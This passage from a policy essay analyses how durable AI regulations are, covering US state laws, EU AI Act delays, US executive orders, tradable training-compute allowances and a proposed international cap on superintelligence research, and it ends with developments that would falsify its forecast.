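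| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Not yet in force |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Delayed |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Kept |
| US order on model reviews | Reportedly shelved in May 2026; another AI order followed in June | Delayed |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, its successor, mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law gives them 72 hours, and its maximum fine for a first violation is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking money in September. In June OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the three state laws into a federal one,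 according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect the laws to cost it much.

The EU's high-risk duties apply to AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and they affect thousands of ordinary companies. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed their start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people. Hardly anyone would defend such apps in public, and their makers have few political allies.

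In the United States, the June executive order set up a classified process for testing advanced models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the secrecy raised the risk that testing would turn into compulsory licensing. But less than two weeks later, the government's export control order against Anthropic showed that it already had some power over releases without a licensing law.

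In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) admits that safety advocates, including Anthropic, concentrated on transparency laws and export controls because these "felt like all that was possible". Because of this selection effect, the survival of mild laws is weak evidence of what would happen to a strict one. Even the mild laws could disappear if Congress overrides them, which is why Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

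### Designs that might last

Compensation works best where the losses are small enough to cover. Companies could pay residents who accept a data center, or a state could pay a builder whose half-finished site it closes. Compensating Nvidia for a loss of $1.1 trillion would take about a seventh of what the US government spends in a year, while Germany settled with all its nuclear companies for €2.43 billion.

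Tradable allowances would give developers a reason to defend a cap on training compute. Suppose the government allowed 10²⁷ operations of frontier training a year and split them into 1,000 allowances of 10²⁴ each. It could give most of them to existing developers for free, and a developer that used less compute could sell what it didn't need. Established companies might then gain from the cap, as with Europe's carbon permits. But newcomers would have to buy allowances from their rivals unless the government held some back for them, and every free allowance it withheld from established companies would reduce their support. The cap would also restrain AI progress less as training became more efficient.

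**Short lead times** leave opponents less time to organize and fewer elections to wait for. Germany passed its exit from nuclear power in 108 days. But rushed rules are more likely to contain mistakes, which make them easier to challenge in court. The order against Anthropic's models took effect within hours and lasted 19 days. A short lead time probably helps only when a law and public opinion already support the restriction.

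**Rules that create beneficiaries** gain defenders after they pass. Illinois's audits, for example, will create firms that earn money from auditing AI developers, and those firms would lobby against repeal. But auditors who depend on developers' fees also have a reason to make the audits undemanding. The reforms Patashnik describes as smothered similarly survived in name only. Independent funding for auditors would reduce this problem, but their budget would then have opponents in Congress.

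An international agreement would weaken the argument about China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research aimed at superintelligence. According to the paper, the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could undermine it. McCandlish's figures suggest how, since smaller frontier training runs are easier to hide. Agreements also need consent from governments that want different things. The vaccine patent waiver took 20 months to negotiate and was much narrower than its sponsors had requested. Even after an agreement is reached, an American president can often leave it without asking Congress.

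Tradable allowances look like the most politically promising option but also one of the least fair. A combination, such as a modest international cap with allowances for newcomers, might do better, but it would need the kind of public pressure that followed the Fukushima disaster.

### What would show the forecast wrong

Several things could happen in the next few years that the forecast does not expect:

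- Congress caps all chip sales or bans large training runs while Trump is president. A disaster involving AI would be the most likely reason, since one ended Germany's support for nuclear power within days.
- Nvidia or another large chip maker backs a cap on its own sales. This would mean that the gain from higher prices was larger than the arithmetic above suggests.
- Texas imposes a statewide moratorium in 2027 and still has it, without major exemptions, two years later.
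- Congress overrides the California, New York and Illinois laws and puts nothing similar in their place. Rules this cheap should survive.
- A developer reaches an agreed limit and stops while a competitor goes past it. Voluntary pacing would then be sturdier than the cigarette companies' behavior before 1971 suggests.

Anthropic's share price will also provide a test of the company's motives. If the price rises whenever a limit Anthropic supports becomes more likely, investors think the limit protects the company from competitors. If the price falls and Anthropic keeps lobbying for the limit, sincere concern becomes the better explanation for its support.
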